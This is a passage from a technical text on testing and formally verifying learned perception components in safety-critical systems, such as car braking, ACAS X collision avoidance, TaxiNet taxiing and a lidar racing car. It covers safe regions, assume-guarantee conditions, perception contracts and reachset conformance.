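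Dreossi and colleagues mention that their method also works without the always-wrong network, in which case all of U⁺ is the region of uncertainty. In the braking example, this widens the region from 17.9–31.0 m/s to 0–31.0 m/s, but the search no longer depends on an unproved claim about which errors are worst. A tester who wants the narrower region should first show, as we did for the original design, that no mixture of right and wrong answers can do more harm than constant misses.

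How the tester computes U⁺ and U⁻ also matters. The braking equation gives the model's exact limits. Dreossi and colleagues had a simulator instead of an equation, so they estimated the safe sets by running it on samples. If an engineer simulated the backup at intervals of 5 m/s, the car would stop in time from 15 m/s and crash from 20 m/s, and the engineer would not see that the true limit is 17.9 m/s. If the engineer then drew the boundary at 19 m/s, some speeds at which the network decides the outcome would go untested. A boundary at 15 m/s is safer, but it still assumes that no unsafe speed lies between two safe samples. The equation guarantees this here, but nothing guarantees it for a simulator with gear changes and several braking modes, like the one in the AlexNet experiment.

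### Proved safe regions for aircraft

A theorem prover can establish the boundary without sampling if the physics is simple enough. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) did this for a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. It has to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

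ACAS X takes its advice mainly from a huge table of scores. An optimisation program computed the scores from a probability model of flight, so the table is not a learned component, but it poses a similar problem because nobody wrote down a reason for each entry. Jeannin and colleagues did not use the table in their proof. They proved which advisories are safe in which situations, then looked up what the table recommends.

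For an advisory to climb, the proof starts from the least that an obedient pilot may do. The aircraft accelerates upwards at a until it reaches the advised climb rate u, and then holds that rate. If its initial vertical speed v is below u, its height after t seconds is

H(t) = vt + at²/2 until t = (u − v)/a,

H(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

The pilot may climb faster but not more slowly. Let the intruder start at horizontal distance r and relative height h, and let c be the closing speed. Heights and vertical speeds are relative to the intruder. The advisory is safe if, at every time t ≥ 0,

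|r − ct| > 500 or h − H(t) < −100.

Whenever the two aircraft are horizontally close, the intruder must be more than 100 ft below the lowest path the pilot may take. For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 800 ft/s, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. The climbing aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. If the pilot reacts at once, the advisory is safe when the intruder starts more than about 4,940 ft away.

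This condition is suitable for a proof, but it refers to every future moment, which makes it impractical for a computer to check in billions of cases. Jeannin and colleagues worked out the boundary of the safe region by hand as a few parabolas and straight lines, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that this description is equivalent to the original condition. Checking an advisory then takes only some arithmetic. The formulas keep quantities such as the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so the same proof covers other values and later versions of the table.

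They checked 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table, and counted a point as a counterexample if the recommended advisory failed the condition and another available advisory passed. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. With no delay, the share was 2.4%. The remaining points include some at which no advisory passes, so not all of them were safe. At those points, as at speeds above 31.0 m/s in the braking example, a better choice by the component under test would not help.

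In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft climbs at 3,000 ft/min while an intruder 4,000 ft away and 1,200 ft higher descends at the same rate. If nobody intervenes, the two aircraft reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 ft apart horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot's aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder comes within 67 ft of its height. Jeannin and colleagues traced this advice largely to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

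Many other counterexamples were less serious because the proof assumed that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them with a later advisory. They then verified a second kind of region, for advisories they call "safeable". An advisory is safeable if some later advisory can still guarantee safety after the pilot has followed the first one for a limited time.

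The change reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one remaining counterexample, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart horizontally and closing slowly, and the table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest later advisory to descend adds only 500 ft/min, which is not enough, and by then it is too late to climb. An advisory not to descend would have been safeable from the start.

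These counts are a poor measure of danger. When the pilot had almost no free acceleration, lengthening the delays reduced the safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million but raised the number of points at which no advisory passes from 11.0 billion to 11.6 billion. With a slower pilot, fewer points have an advisory that passes, and points without one are not counted as safeable counterexamples.

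The proved boundary is conservative. An advisory that passes is safe in the model, but one that fails may also be safe, so errors at the boundary only add tests. Jeannin and colleagues state that the comparison with the table is a test, not a proof. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so the highest-scoring advisory in the middle of a cell may not be the highest-scoring one at any of its corners. The check also assumed that the positions and speeds of both aircraft were known exactly.

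The region also depends on the intruder flying straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, let the intruder manoeuvre by modelling the encounter as a game in which the pilot needs a strategy that wins whatever the intruder does. They still had to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy works against an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

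Such proofs used to take a lot of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts this work at hundreds of hours for the ACAS X proof and presents a method that derives the explicit boundary from the trajectory automatically. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the safety of the explicit version follows from the original theorem with little further effort.

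### Choosing test states with a model checker

A tester can use the safe regions for ACAS X to see which choices are acceptable, but still has to look up the choice at every point. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) reduce the number of points by ranking them. They test policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. They model the surroundings as a Markov decision process, a list of states and actions with the probability of each possible next state.

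For every state s, a probabilistic model checker calculates the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve, e_opt(s), and the lowest, e_pes(s). If e_pes(s) is at least the user's required probability δ, every policy is safe enough from s. If e_opt(s) < δ, no policy is. The remaining states, where the choice of policy determines whether the requirement is met, form a region of uncertainty. Because e_pes(s) covers every possible policy, including those that are right in some states and wrong in others, the real policy cannot do worse within the model. If we analysed the altered braking example this way, assuming the camera may report or miss the obstacle at each moment, the analysis would include the case of a single report at 20 m, and the lower limit would fall below 16 m/s.

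The rank of a state is the largest difference that one action can make:

rank(s) = max over actions a, b of [e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, b)],

where e_opt(s, a) is the best probability still achievable after taking action a. A state next to a cliff ranks high if one step leads over the edge and another leads away from it. The tool asks the policy what it would do in the highest-ranked states, deletes the actions that the policy did not choose, and recalculates both estimates. Each round moves the estimates closer together and settles further states, including many in which nobody has queried the policy.

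Pranger and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with 196 states, in which an agent has to avoid lava surrounded by slippery tiles. After 33 queries the tool had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When it used the same estimates but chose states at random, it had to query almost all of them. A larger example, a drone flying between buildings in wind, had 25,517 states. At one wind setting, ranking the states cut the time for a complete result from 1,793 to 270 seconds. For the two strongest winds, the tool found 15 and 775 states from which the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed. The drone policies came from earlier work that had designed them to be safe, so this example is better evidence about the ranking than about learned behaviour.

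The third example was an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, too many to query one by one. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, treating the whole group as unsafe if any test failed and as safe otherwise. With groups of about 25 states, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. Grouping also removed the guarantee, since an untested state in a group marked safe can still be unsafe.

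This method is also harder to apply when the learned component processes camera images. A policy in these experiments always takes the same action in the same state, so one query shows what it will do there. "Obstacle at 40 m, car at 25 m/s" is one state of the braking model, but it corresponds to many images that differ in light, weather and background, and the network may recognise the obstacle in some and miss it in others. A model checker can show that this state is worth testing, but the tester still has to sample the images.

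## Working out what the learned component must do for the proof to hold

The region of uncertainty is where a network's answers matter, but testers also have to decide which answers to accept there. Requiring a correct answer for every image is usually too strict, because the rest of the system can tolerate many errors. Engineers can work out which errors it can tolerate from the controller and the physics, without analysing the network. This gives them a condition on the network's outputs that would complete the proof, and they then have to test whether the network meets it.

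### Splitting the proof in two

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way of proving a property of a system one part at a time. For a system with parts M₁ and M₂ and a required property P, an engineer looks for an assumption A and shows that

1. M₁ has property P whenever it is part of a system that satisfies A, and
2. M₂ satisfies A, whatever it is connected to.

The whole system then has property P. In the usual notation,

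⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩,

where ∥ means that the parts run together and "true" means that nothing is assumed.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues put the controller and the machine's physical behaviour in M₁, and the camera and the perception network in M₂. A model checker can verify step 1. Nobody can prove step 2 because there is no mathematical description of camera images, so tests or a runtime monitor have to take the place of a proof.

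Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition that still makes the whole system meet its specification. A stronger assumption, such as "the network is always right", would also make step 1 work, but a network can break it constantly without causing harm. The weakest assumption is the A for which, for every possible M₂, M₁ ∥ M₂ has property P exactly when M₂ satisfies A. If a network can break this condition, the combined system can fail in the model.

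### The condition in the braking example

In the invented braking example, M₁ is the car with its brakes and its backup. Suppose that once the network reports the obstacle, the car brakes until it stops, which takes v²/16 metres. At speeds the backup cannot handle, the weakest assumption is therefore that the network reports the obstacle at least once before the range falls to v²/16 metres. At 25 m/s, that distance is 625/16, or about 39 m. The car goes from 60 m to 39 m in 0.84 seconds, and one report in that time is enough.

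| Speed (m/s) | Range by which the network must report (m) | Time available (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No report needed | – |
| 20 | 25.0 | 1.75 |
| 25 | 39.1 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 56.3 | 0.13 |
| 35 | 76.6, beyond the camera's range | None |

At 25 m/s, a miss at 50 m is harmless if the network reports the obstacle at 45 m. Accuracy over all images is therefore the wrong measure. Suppose a test set contains images at evenly spaced distances from 0 to 60 m. One network misses every obstacle beyond 45 m and reports every nearer one, so its accuracy is only 75%, but the car always stops in time from 25 m/s. Another network recognises 19 obstacles out of 20 at every distance but never the twentieth, perhaps a white trailer, so its accuracy is 95%, but the car hits every white trailer.

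The table also shows a serious weakness of the method: it can produce a condition that no network can meet. This happens at 35 m/s, and at any other speed above 31.0 m/s. Speeds just below that limit are more awkward, because the condition can be met in theory but may be impossible to meet in practice. At 30.5 m/s, for example, the network has 0.06 seconds to report the obstacle, and a camera that takes ten images a second may not take one in that time.

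The condition also depends on the controller. If the car brakes only while the network reports the obstacle, one report is no longer enough. A car travelling at 25 m/s that starts braking at 39 m has no distance to spare, so the network must keep reporting the obstacle until the backup takes over at 20 m, almost 0.9 seconds later. A small change to the braking software can therefore make a harmless miss dangerous, and testers must recalculate the condition after such a change before reusing old test results.

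### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this calculation for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The specification requires the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of its direction.

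In the simplest version, the lateral position can be left, centre or right, with boundaries 2.7 m on either side of the centreline. The heading can be left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 12°. This gives nine possible true states and nine possible network outputs. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead.

1. Remove the camera and the network, and let the controller receive any of the nine outputs at every step, however wrong.
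2. Build the state machine of everything that the controller and the aircraft could then do, with an error state for every violation of the specification.
3. Hide all the signals except those that the assumption may mention, such as the network's outputs.
4. Merge the situations that the same visible sequence could lead to. If any of them is an error, treat the merged situation as an error.
5. Place no restriction on sequences that the controller and the aircraft could never take part in.
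6. Delete the error state. The sequences of outputs that remain make up the weakest assumption.

The network's output affects the aircraft only through the controller's command, and each command corresponds to three of the nine outputs. For example, the controller commands the aircraft to go straight if the network outputs "centre, straight", "left, pointing right" or "right, pointing left". The published assumption therefore reduces to a short table.

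| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| Left, straight | Straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 3 of 9 |
| Right, straight | Straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 of 9 |

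Suppose the aircraft is in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly reports that it is on the left. The controller steers right, leaving the aircraft on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right. That first error has done no harm, but the next output must make the controller steer left, because going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and turning right again would exceed the permitted angle.

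The assumption has seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together, and took 0.08 seconds to compute. Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with finer divisions of the lateral position. With 51 intervals, the assumption had 151 states and took 2.9 seconds. With 101 intervals, it had 301 states and took 81.5 seconds, and the state machine for the controller and aircraft had grown to 92,709 states. The assumption is still small enough to run on board, but computing it took 28 times as long when the number of intervals roughly doubled. A system with more than two quantities to track could soon become too large to analyze this way.

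### Using the condition as a test oracle and a monitor

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test has passed. To use the assumption as an oracle, a tester runs the network on a sequence of images and follows its outputs through the assumption's states. The test fails if an output has no permitted transition. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose this use but leave it to future work.

The images must depend on the network's outputs. Suppose they come from a recording of an aircraft that stays on the centreline. If the network wrongly reports "left" for the first image, the assumption moves to the state in which the aircraft is on the right and must steer left. The second image still shows the aircraft on the centreline, so a correct answer to it counts as a failure. A simulator avoids this problem by moving the aircraft according to the network's outputs.

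For single images, Păsăreanu and colleagues extract local specifications from the assumption. One requires the network to output "centre, pointing right", "right, straight" or "right, pointing right" if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right. The tester needs to know the true state for each image but not what came before it. A network that meets all the local specifications also meets the assumption.

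Local specifications also catch a fault that sequences can miss. A network that reported "centre, straight" for every image would satisfy the assumption, because in the model the aircraft starts in the centre, the controller always steers straight, and nothing pushes the aircraft off course. On a real taxiway, a gust of wind or an uneven tyre would push it off course. The local specifications would expose the fault, because the network would also report "centre, straight" for an image taken from the right edge. They do not cover "left, pointing right" or "right, pointing left", because the aircraft never reaches either state in the model.

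The runtime monitor depends on the model in the same way. It cannot use the aircraft's true position, which the network is needed to estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a version of the assumption that uses only the network's outputs. The monitor starts from the known initial position and works out each later one from the outputs, which is possible because every command in the model has a single, certain result. If an output would lead to an unsafe command, the monitor stops the system before the controller acts on it. If the model included wind, the same outputs could lead to several positions, and the merging step would reject any sequence that was unsafe for one of them. The assumption would become stricter, and Păsăreanu and colleagues note that an assumption restricted to the outputs can even be empty, meaning that no sequence of outputs is safe.

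They checked with the probabilistic model checker PRISM that the monitored system never violates its specification in the model. They also calculated the probability that the monitor would intervene, using error rates measured on 11,108 images. This probability tended to 1 as the run became longer, but rose much more slowly for a more accurate network. The error rates printed beside their monitor code give a probability of about 8% that the monitor stops the aircraft by the second reading, so with a network like this one the aircraft would hardly ever reach the runway.

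### Replacing the network with its error rates

A network either satisfies the weakest assumption or fails it, however rare its errors are. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates the probability that the same aircraft violates its specification. The analysis replaces the camera and network with an abstraction built from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. The counts for the heading were as follows.

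| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the abstraction outputs "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. Together with the controller and the aircraft, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a state machine in which every transition has a fixed probability. PRISM can analyse 30 steps of it in under a tenth of a second, whatever the size of the network.

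The counts are only estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the result. This was much harder, and they could not get beyond four steps within the two-hour time limit. They then added a check on the network's internal values that rejects suspicious images. When an image is rejected, the system takes another. About 82% of the images passed. The network's accuracy for the heading rose from 70% to 76% on those images, and the calculated probability of an accident fell.

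The calculation assumes that every image is an independent sample from one fixed distribution. Real errors come in runs, because the fog or shadow that hides an obstacle in one image usually hides it in the next. In the braking example at 25 m/s, a camera that takes ten images a second can take nine between 60 m and 39 m. If the network misses the obstacle in 10% of images, independently each time, it misses all nine once in a billion approaches. If it instead misses the obstacle in every image on one approach in ten and in none on the rest, the confusion matrix is the same, but the car crashes once in ten approaches.

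Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found a similar effect when they divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate abstraction for each lighting condition and calculated the probability of an excessive deviation over two periods of 20 steps. They calculated this for the worst starting distribution among those in which the aircraft is centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

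| Light in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all images | 0.307 |

Using the single matrix amounts to assuming that the light changes at random at every step. This overstates the danger in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. A tester who saw only the combined figure would not know to spend most of the remaining effort on poor light. Watson and colleagues still treat the errors within each period as independent, so a network that fails for five seconds at a particular skid mark would look safer than it is. An expert also has to identify the relevant conditions in advance and supply images for each.

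### Letting the permitted error vary

A perception contract limits how far a network's estimate may be from the true state, and the limit can vary with that state. The idea comes from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a contract M as a function that assigns each true state x a set of permitted estimates M(x). Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave. The contract must meet two requirements.

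- Correctness: if the system is in R and the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the next state is also in R.
- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment considered, the network's actual estimate lies in M(x).

Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary verification tools because the proof does not involve the network. They test conformance by comparing the network's estimates with the true states.

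Suppose the network in the braking example estimates the distance to the obstacle, and the car starts braking when the estimate is no more than 10 m above its stopping distance. At 25 m/s, the car brakes at an estimate of 49 m or less. With ten images a second, the last image that leaves enough room to stop shows the obstacle between 39.1 and 41.6 m away. The contract therefore has to require an estimate of at most 49 m once the obstacle is within 41.6 m. It can allow any estimate at longer distances, because another image will follow in time. A fixed error bound would have to be 7.5 m at every distance, so a network that was wrong by 10 m at a distance of 60 m would fail, even though that error is harmless.

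*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), reports that fixed bounds become too restrictive as the surroundings vary more. Programs that construct contracts search for one that is always correct and agrees with as much of the collected data as possible. Researchers have used such contracts for lane keeping, formation flight and automated landing. In the landing study, they narrowed the range of conditions until a contract met both requirements, and so found the light levels and sun angles at which landing was safe. From this, testers also know to look next at the edges of that range.

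If a network sometimes breaks its contract, the proof no longer applies, and the contract doesn't measure how unsafe the system has become. The survey describes a compromise that uses a tool called Pacti to calculate how reliable the network must be for the whole system to succeed with a chosen probability. A contract that sets this level of reliability can tolerate an occasional dangerous error, and testers can use a confusion matrix to check whether the network meets it, but runs of errors become a problem again.

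### Contract tests in a driving simulator

*Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, uses contracts to find out which part of a simulated car was responsible for its crashes. InterFuser, a publicly available driving agent, drove the car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The perception contract required the agent to place other cars in the correct lane, with at most 2 m of error in one direction along the road, and never to mistake a car ahead for one behind. The control contract required it to brake whenever its own estimates put the nearest car ahead within its braking distance plus 1 m. A model checker verified that these contracts, together with others about the surroundings, rule out crashes.

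Goyal and colleagues generated 144 motorway situations with two other cars and ran each in two kinds of weather. The 288 runs produced 62 crashes. Perception broke its contract at some point in 169 runs, at least 107 of which had no crash, so the team looked only at the last dangerous stretch before each crash. Perception broke its contract in 58 of these stretches and control in 52. When they divided the control part further, they found that the software often failed to brake even though its planner had detected the danger.

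In three crashes, neither perception nor control had broken a contract. This should be impossible according to the proof, so something outside the two components had to be wrong. Goyal and colleagues traced all three crashes to cars that hit the agent's car while changing lanes and dragged it forwards. The simulator recorded each of these as a frontal collision.

The counts show which component broke its contract, but they do not show that a better component would have prevented the crash. The car still had room to brake at some point in the last dangerous stretch in only one of the 62 crashes. InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 m. At the braking rate of 4.6 m/s² that Goyal and colleagues assumed, a car can stop within 20 m only if it is travelling at about 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) or less, which is slow for a motorway. Many of these tests may therefore have required something that no network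 with this range could do, as in the braking example at 35 m/s.

Miao and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to test whether a contract can also correct a network's errors during driving. Their car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front on three tracks, in six kinds of weather and with three controllers. When it was given the true distances from the simulator, it completed all 54 combinations safely. When it used a lane detector from 2018 and an object detector from 2023 instead, it failed in all 45 combinations with fog or rain and in none of the others.

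The correction reverses the contract. For an estimate y, it considers every true state that could have produced y,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)},

and gives the controller the most dangerous of them. If the network estimates 45 m but the true distance could be anything from 35 to 50 m, the controller acts as if it were 35 m. This made 33 of the 45 failed combinations safe and increased the driving time by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had been outside the calculated set.

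Miao and colleagues trained a second network to predict the set instead of deriving it from a proved contract. They used about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, and on new data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their safety theorem requires 100%. Even with a rate above 90%, the system failed in 12 of 45 difficult combinations, probably because a single badly timed error can cause a crash. Testers can learn more from the states where the set misses the true state than from the overall rate.

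### Where the true state comes from

Confusion matrices, local specifications and conformance tests all require the true state for each image. A simulator provides it automatically, which is why almost all the results above come from simulators. Mitra and colleagues point out that labelled real-world data is expensive to collect and that a simulation may not reflect the conditions in which the system will operate.

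A tester can sometimes recover the truth afterwards. In the braking example, a test driver can approach a stationary obstacle slowly and stop beside it. The record of wheel rotations then gives the distance at which the camera took each earlier image, and the tester can check whether the network would have reported the obstacle by 39 m. This does not work for an obstacle that moves, or for one that neither the network nor the driver noticed.

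## Assumptions about the physical world, the sensors and the simulator

Every limit in the braking example depends on the brakes achieving 8 m/s². On a wet road they may achieve only 5 m/s². The car then needs v²/10 metres to stop instead of v²/16. The backup starts braking 20 m from the obstacle, so it can stop the car only from speeds up to √200, or 14.1 m/s. The test plan left out speeds below 17.9 m/s because the proof covered them. Between 14.1 and 17.9 m/s, the car is therefore unsafe without a working detector, and nobody has tested the detector at those speeds. If the detector misses the obstacle at 17 m/s, the car hits it at 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

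The wrong braking figure also makes the tests that the plan does include unreliable. At 20 m/s, the network has to report an obstacle at least 25 m away on a dry road and at least 40 m away on a wet one. A network that always reports obstacles at 30 m would pass the test and still cause a crash in the rain. Above 24.5 m/s on the wet road, even a perfect network could not prevent a collision, because the stopping distance exceeds the camera's 60 m range.

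The figure of 8 m/s² may also be built into the safety software. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a car at position x that must not pass a stop sign at m. It brakes at b, can accelerate at A, and makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. It may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

Software can check this condition on board and block any unsafe acceleration. For a car at 15 m/s with A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, a check that assumes b = 8 m/s² lets the car accelerate until it is 16 m from the sign. On the wet road, the limit should be 24.6 m. A car 16 m from the sign cannot stop in time on that road, even if it brakes at once.

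Fulton and colleagues find three assumptions behind the usual methods for verifying such systems:

- The software already has the positions of all relevant objects as numbers, at least within a known error.
- The designers know which actions the vehicle and everyone else on the road might take.
- The designers have equations of motion accurate enough to predict what those actions will do.

The braking example includes all three assumptions, with a camera range of 60 m, a stationary obstacle and a deceleration of 8 m/s². A tester can use the list to look for unstated assumptions in a particular proof.

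### What published proofs leave unstated

Many proofs assume such conditions. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, making 637 tag assignments in total, and grouped the tags into four categories.

| Category | Share of tags | What it includes |
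|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | Mathematical form and accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, simulators and other fixed tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | Starting states, limits of brakes and motors, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise and delay, detection errors |

Two tags, for the form of the model and for its accuracy, account for 49.8% of the total. Assumptions specific to neural networks account for 4.0%. Li and colleagues found that most papers with a neural network treated it like any other mathematical function, for example by assuming it was smooth, and stated nothing about its particular behaviour.

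A list of assumptions copied from a published proof into a test plan will therefore include little about sensors and networks. The proof may still depend on assumptions about them, so the tester has to go through the chain from the sensor to the controller and identify what the proof requires at each step. Many of the safety guarantees in the survey also hold only from a declared set of starting states. Behaviour that starts outside this set is residual, even if the paper calls the system safe.

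Li and colleagues also give an example of a well-stated sensing assumption, taken from a proof by Yang and Ozay, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The braking example could use the same form. At 25 m/s, a camera running at ten images a second captures at least eight images before the range falls to 39 m. On a dry road, it would be enough to assume at most seven misses in any eight consecutive images, which a tester can check by counting.

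The survey's percentages are approximate. Li and colleagues tagged the assumptions by hand, and they warn that the broad tag for the form of the model may include some that belong under sensing or neural networks. Their search probably found too many papers on modelling and too few on perception or on systems in use. To save space, some authors may have left out assumptions they knew about. The figures also count only stated assumptions and weight them equally, although one unstated assumption about a camera can matter more than ten stated ones about differential equations.

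### Testing a model against recordings

Once an assumption includes a number, testers can compare it with recordings of the real system. A common criterion is reachset conformance, which requires the model to allow everything the real system does. Let Y_k(M) be the set of outputs that the model allows at time step k, and Y_k(T) the set that the real system can produce from the same starting state with the same inputs. The model is reachset-conformant if

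Y_k(T) ⊆ Y_k(M)

for every time step, starting state and sequence of inputs. If Y_k(M) contains no unsafe output, neither does Y_k(T), so a safety proof for the model carries over. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is both sufficient and necessary for transferring safety properties.

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary model and widens it until it fits the data.

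1. Write a model that predicts a single outcome, from physics or from earlier data.
2. Add disturbances with bounded size, which stand for modelling errors, outside influences and measurement noise.
3. Record runs of the real system, including the starting state, the inputs and the measured outputs.
4. Find the smallest bounds for which every measurement lies within the model's range at that time step.
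5. Check whether the resulting ranges include anything unsafe.

Suppose the model of the car allows a constant deceleration between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², and testers record two stops from 20 m/s.

| Time (s) | Speeds the model allows (m/s) | Dry road (m/s) | Damp road (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.75–16.25 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| 1.0 | 11.5–12.5 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| 1.5 | 7.25–8.75 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| 2.0 | 3.0–5.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

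The damp run does not conform, although the dry run does. The smallest correction widens the range of decelerations to 7.0–8.5 m/s². This lowers the highest speed from which the backup provably stops the car from 17.3 to 16.7 m/s, and the speeds between those two return to the test list.

Step 4 requires the smallest bounds because a model can also conform by allowing almost any behaviour. If the deceleration could be anywhere between 0 and 8.5 m/s², the model would fit every recording, but it would also include a car with no brakes, so no speed would be provably safe.

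Reachset conformance treats each moment separately, which is enough for a requirement such as "never hit the obstacle". A requirement that connects several moments, such as "the speed never rises again during braking", needs a stricter test. One such test is trace conformance, which *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) illustrates with a pendulum. A single run of the model must match the measured angles at all time steps, whereas reachset conformance only requires each angle to lie in that step's interval.

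Testers also have to record which set of equations applied at the start of each test. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) includes this in its definition of a test case, because a robot arm moves differently once it touches a surface.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that no finite number of recordings can establish conformance for every possible run. Lützow and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to their models and describe the predictions as conservative even in untested conditions. But the bounds come from recordings, and a tester could not infer a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a wet road from the two stops in the table. A tester who wants the model to cover wet roads has to record braking on wet roads.

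Recording every combination of parts and conditions would take a long time. Lützow and colleagues prove that connecting conformant models of subsystems in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a conformant model of the whole system. For four subsystems with three variants each, this requires 12 subsystem analyses instead of 81 analyses of the complete system. They applied the method to a test bench for car brakes, modelling a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone. A bench test can characterise the brakes this way, but data on the grip between tyre and road still has to come from driving.

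### A verified racing car that hit the walls

A study of a small racing car shows how much a single wrong assumption about a sensor can matter. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer the car through corridors with right-angled turns. The networks received distances from a lidar, a sensor that measures how far its laser beams travel before hitting something. The car drove at up to about 2.4 m/s with a constant throttle.

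The proof covered seven seconds of driving, enough for one turn, from any starting point in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor. The specification required that the car never come within 0.3 m of a wall. The verification tool combined the network with equations for the car's motion and for the distance along each beam. A full scan had 1,081 beams, but the tool could handle about 40 at most, so most of the networks used 21.

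Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve 21-beam networks with two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, and the tool verified seven of them. They then drove the real car ten times with each network in corridors of the same dimensions. Some surfaces reflected the laser, and a reflected beam made it look as if there was no wall in that direction. They did one set of runs with most of these surfaces covered and another with none covered.

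| Networks | Result of the proof attempt | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trained with DDPG | Verified | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | Not finished | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 5 trained with TD3 | Verified | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Covering the surfaces reduced crashes from 44 to 11 in 120 runs. Ivanov and colleagues also attribute the remaining crashes to lidar faults, which they could not eliminate completely. In the corridors with uncovered surfaces, the two verified DDPG networks did worse than the four that the tool had failed to verify. The proof included the turn where the verified networks crashed, so a test plan that skipped everything in the proof would have missed those crashes.

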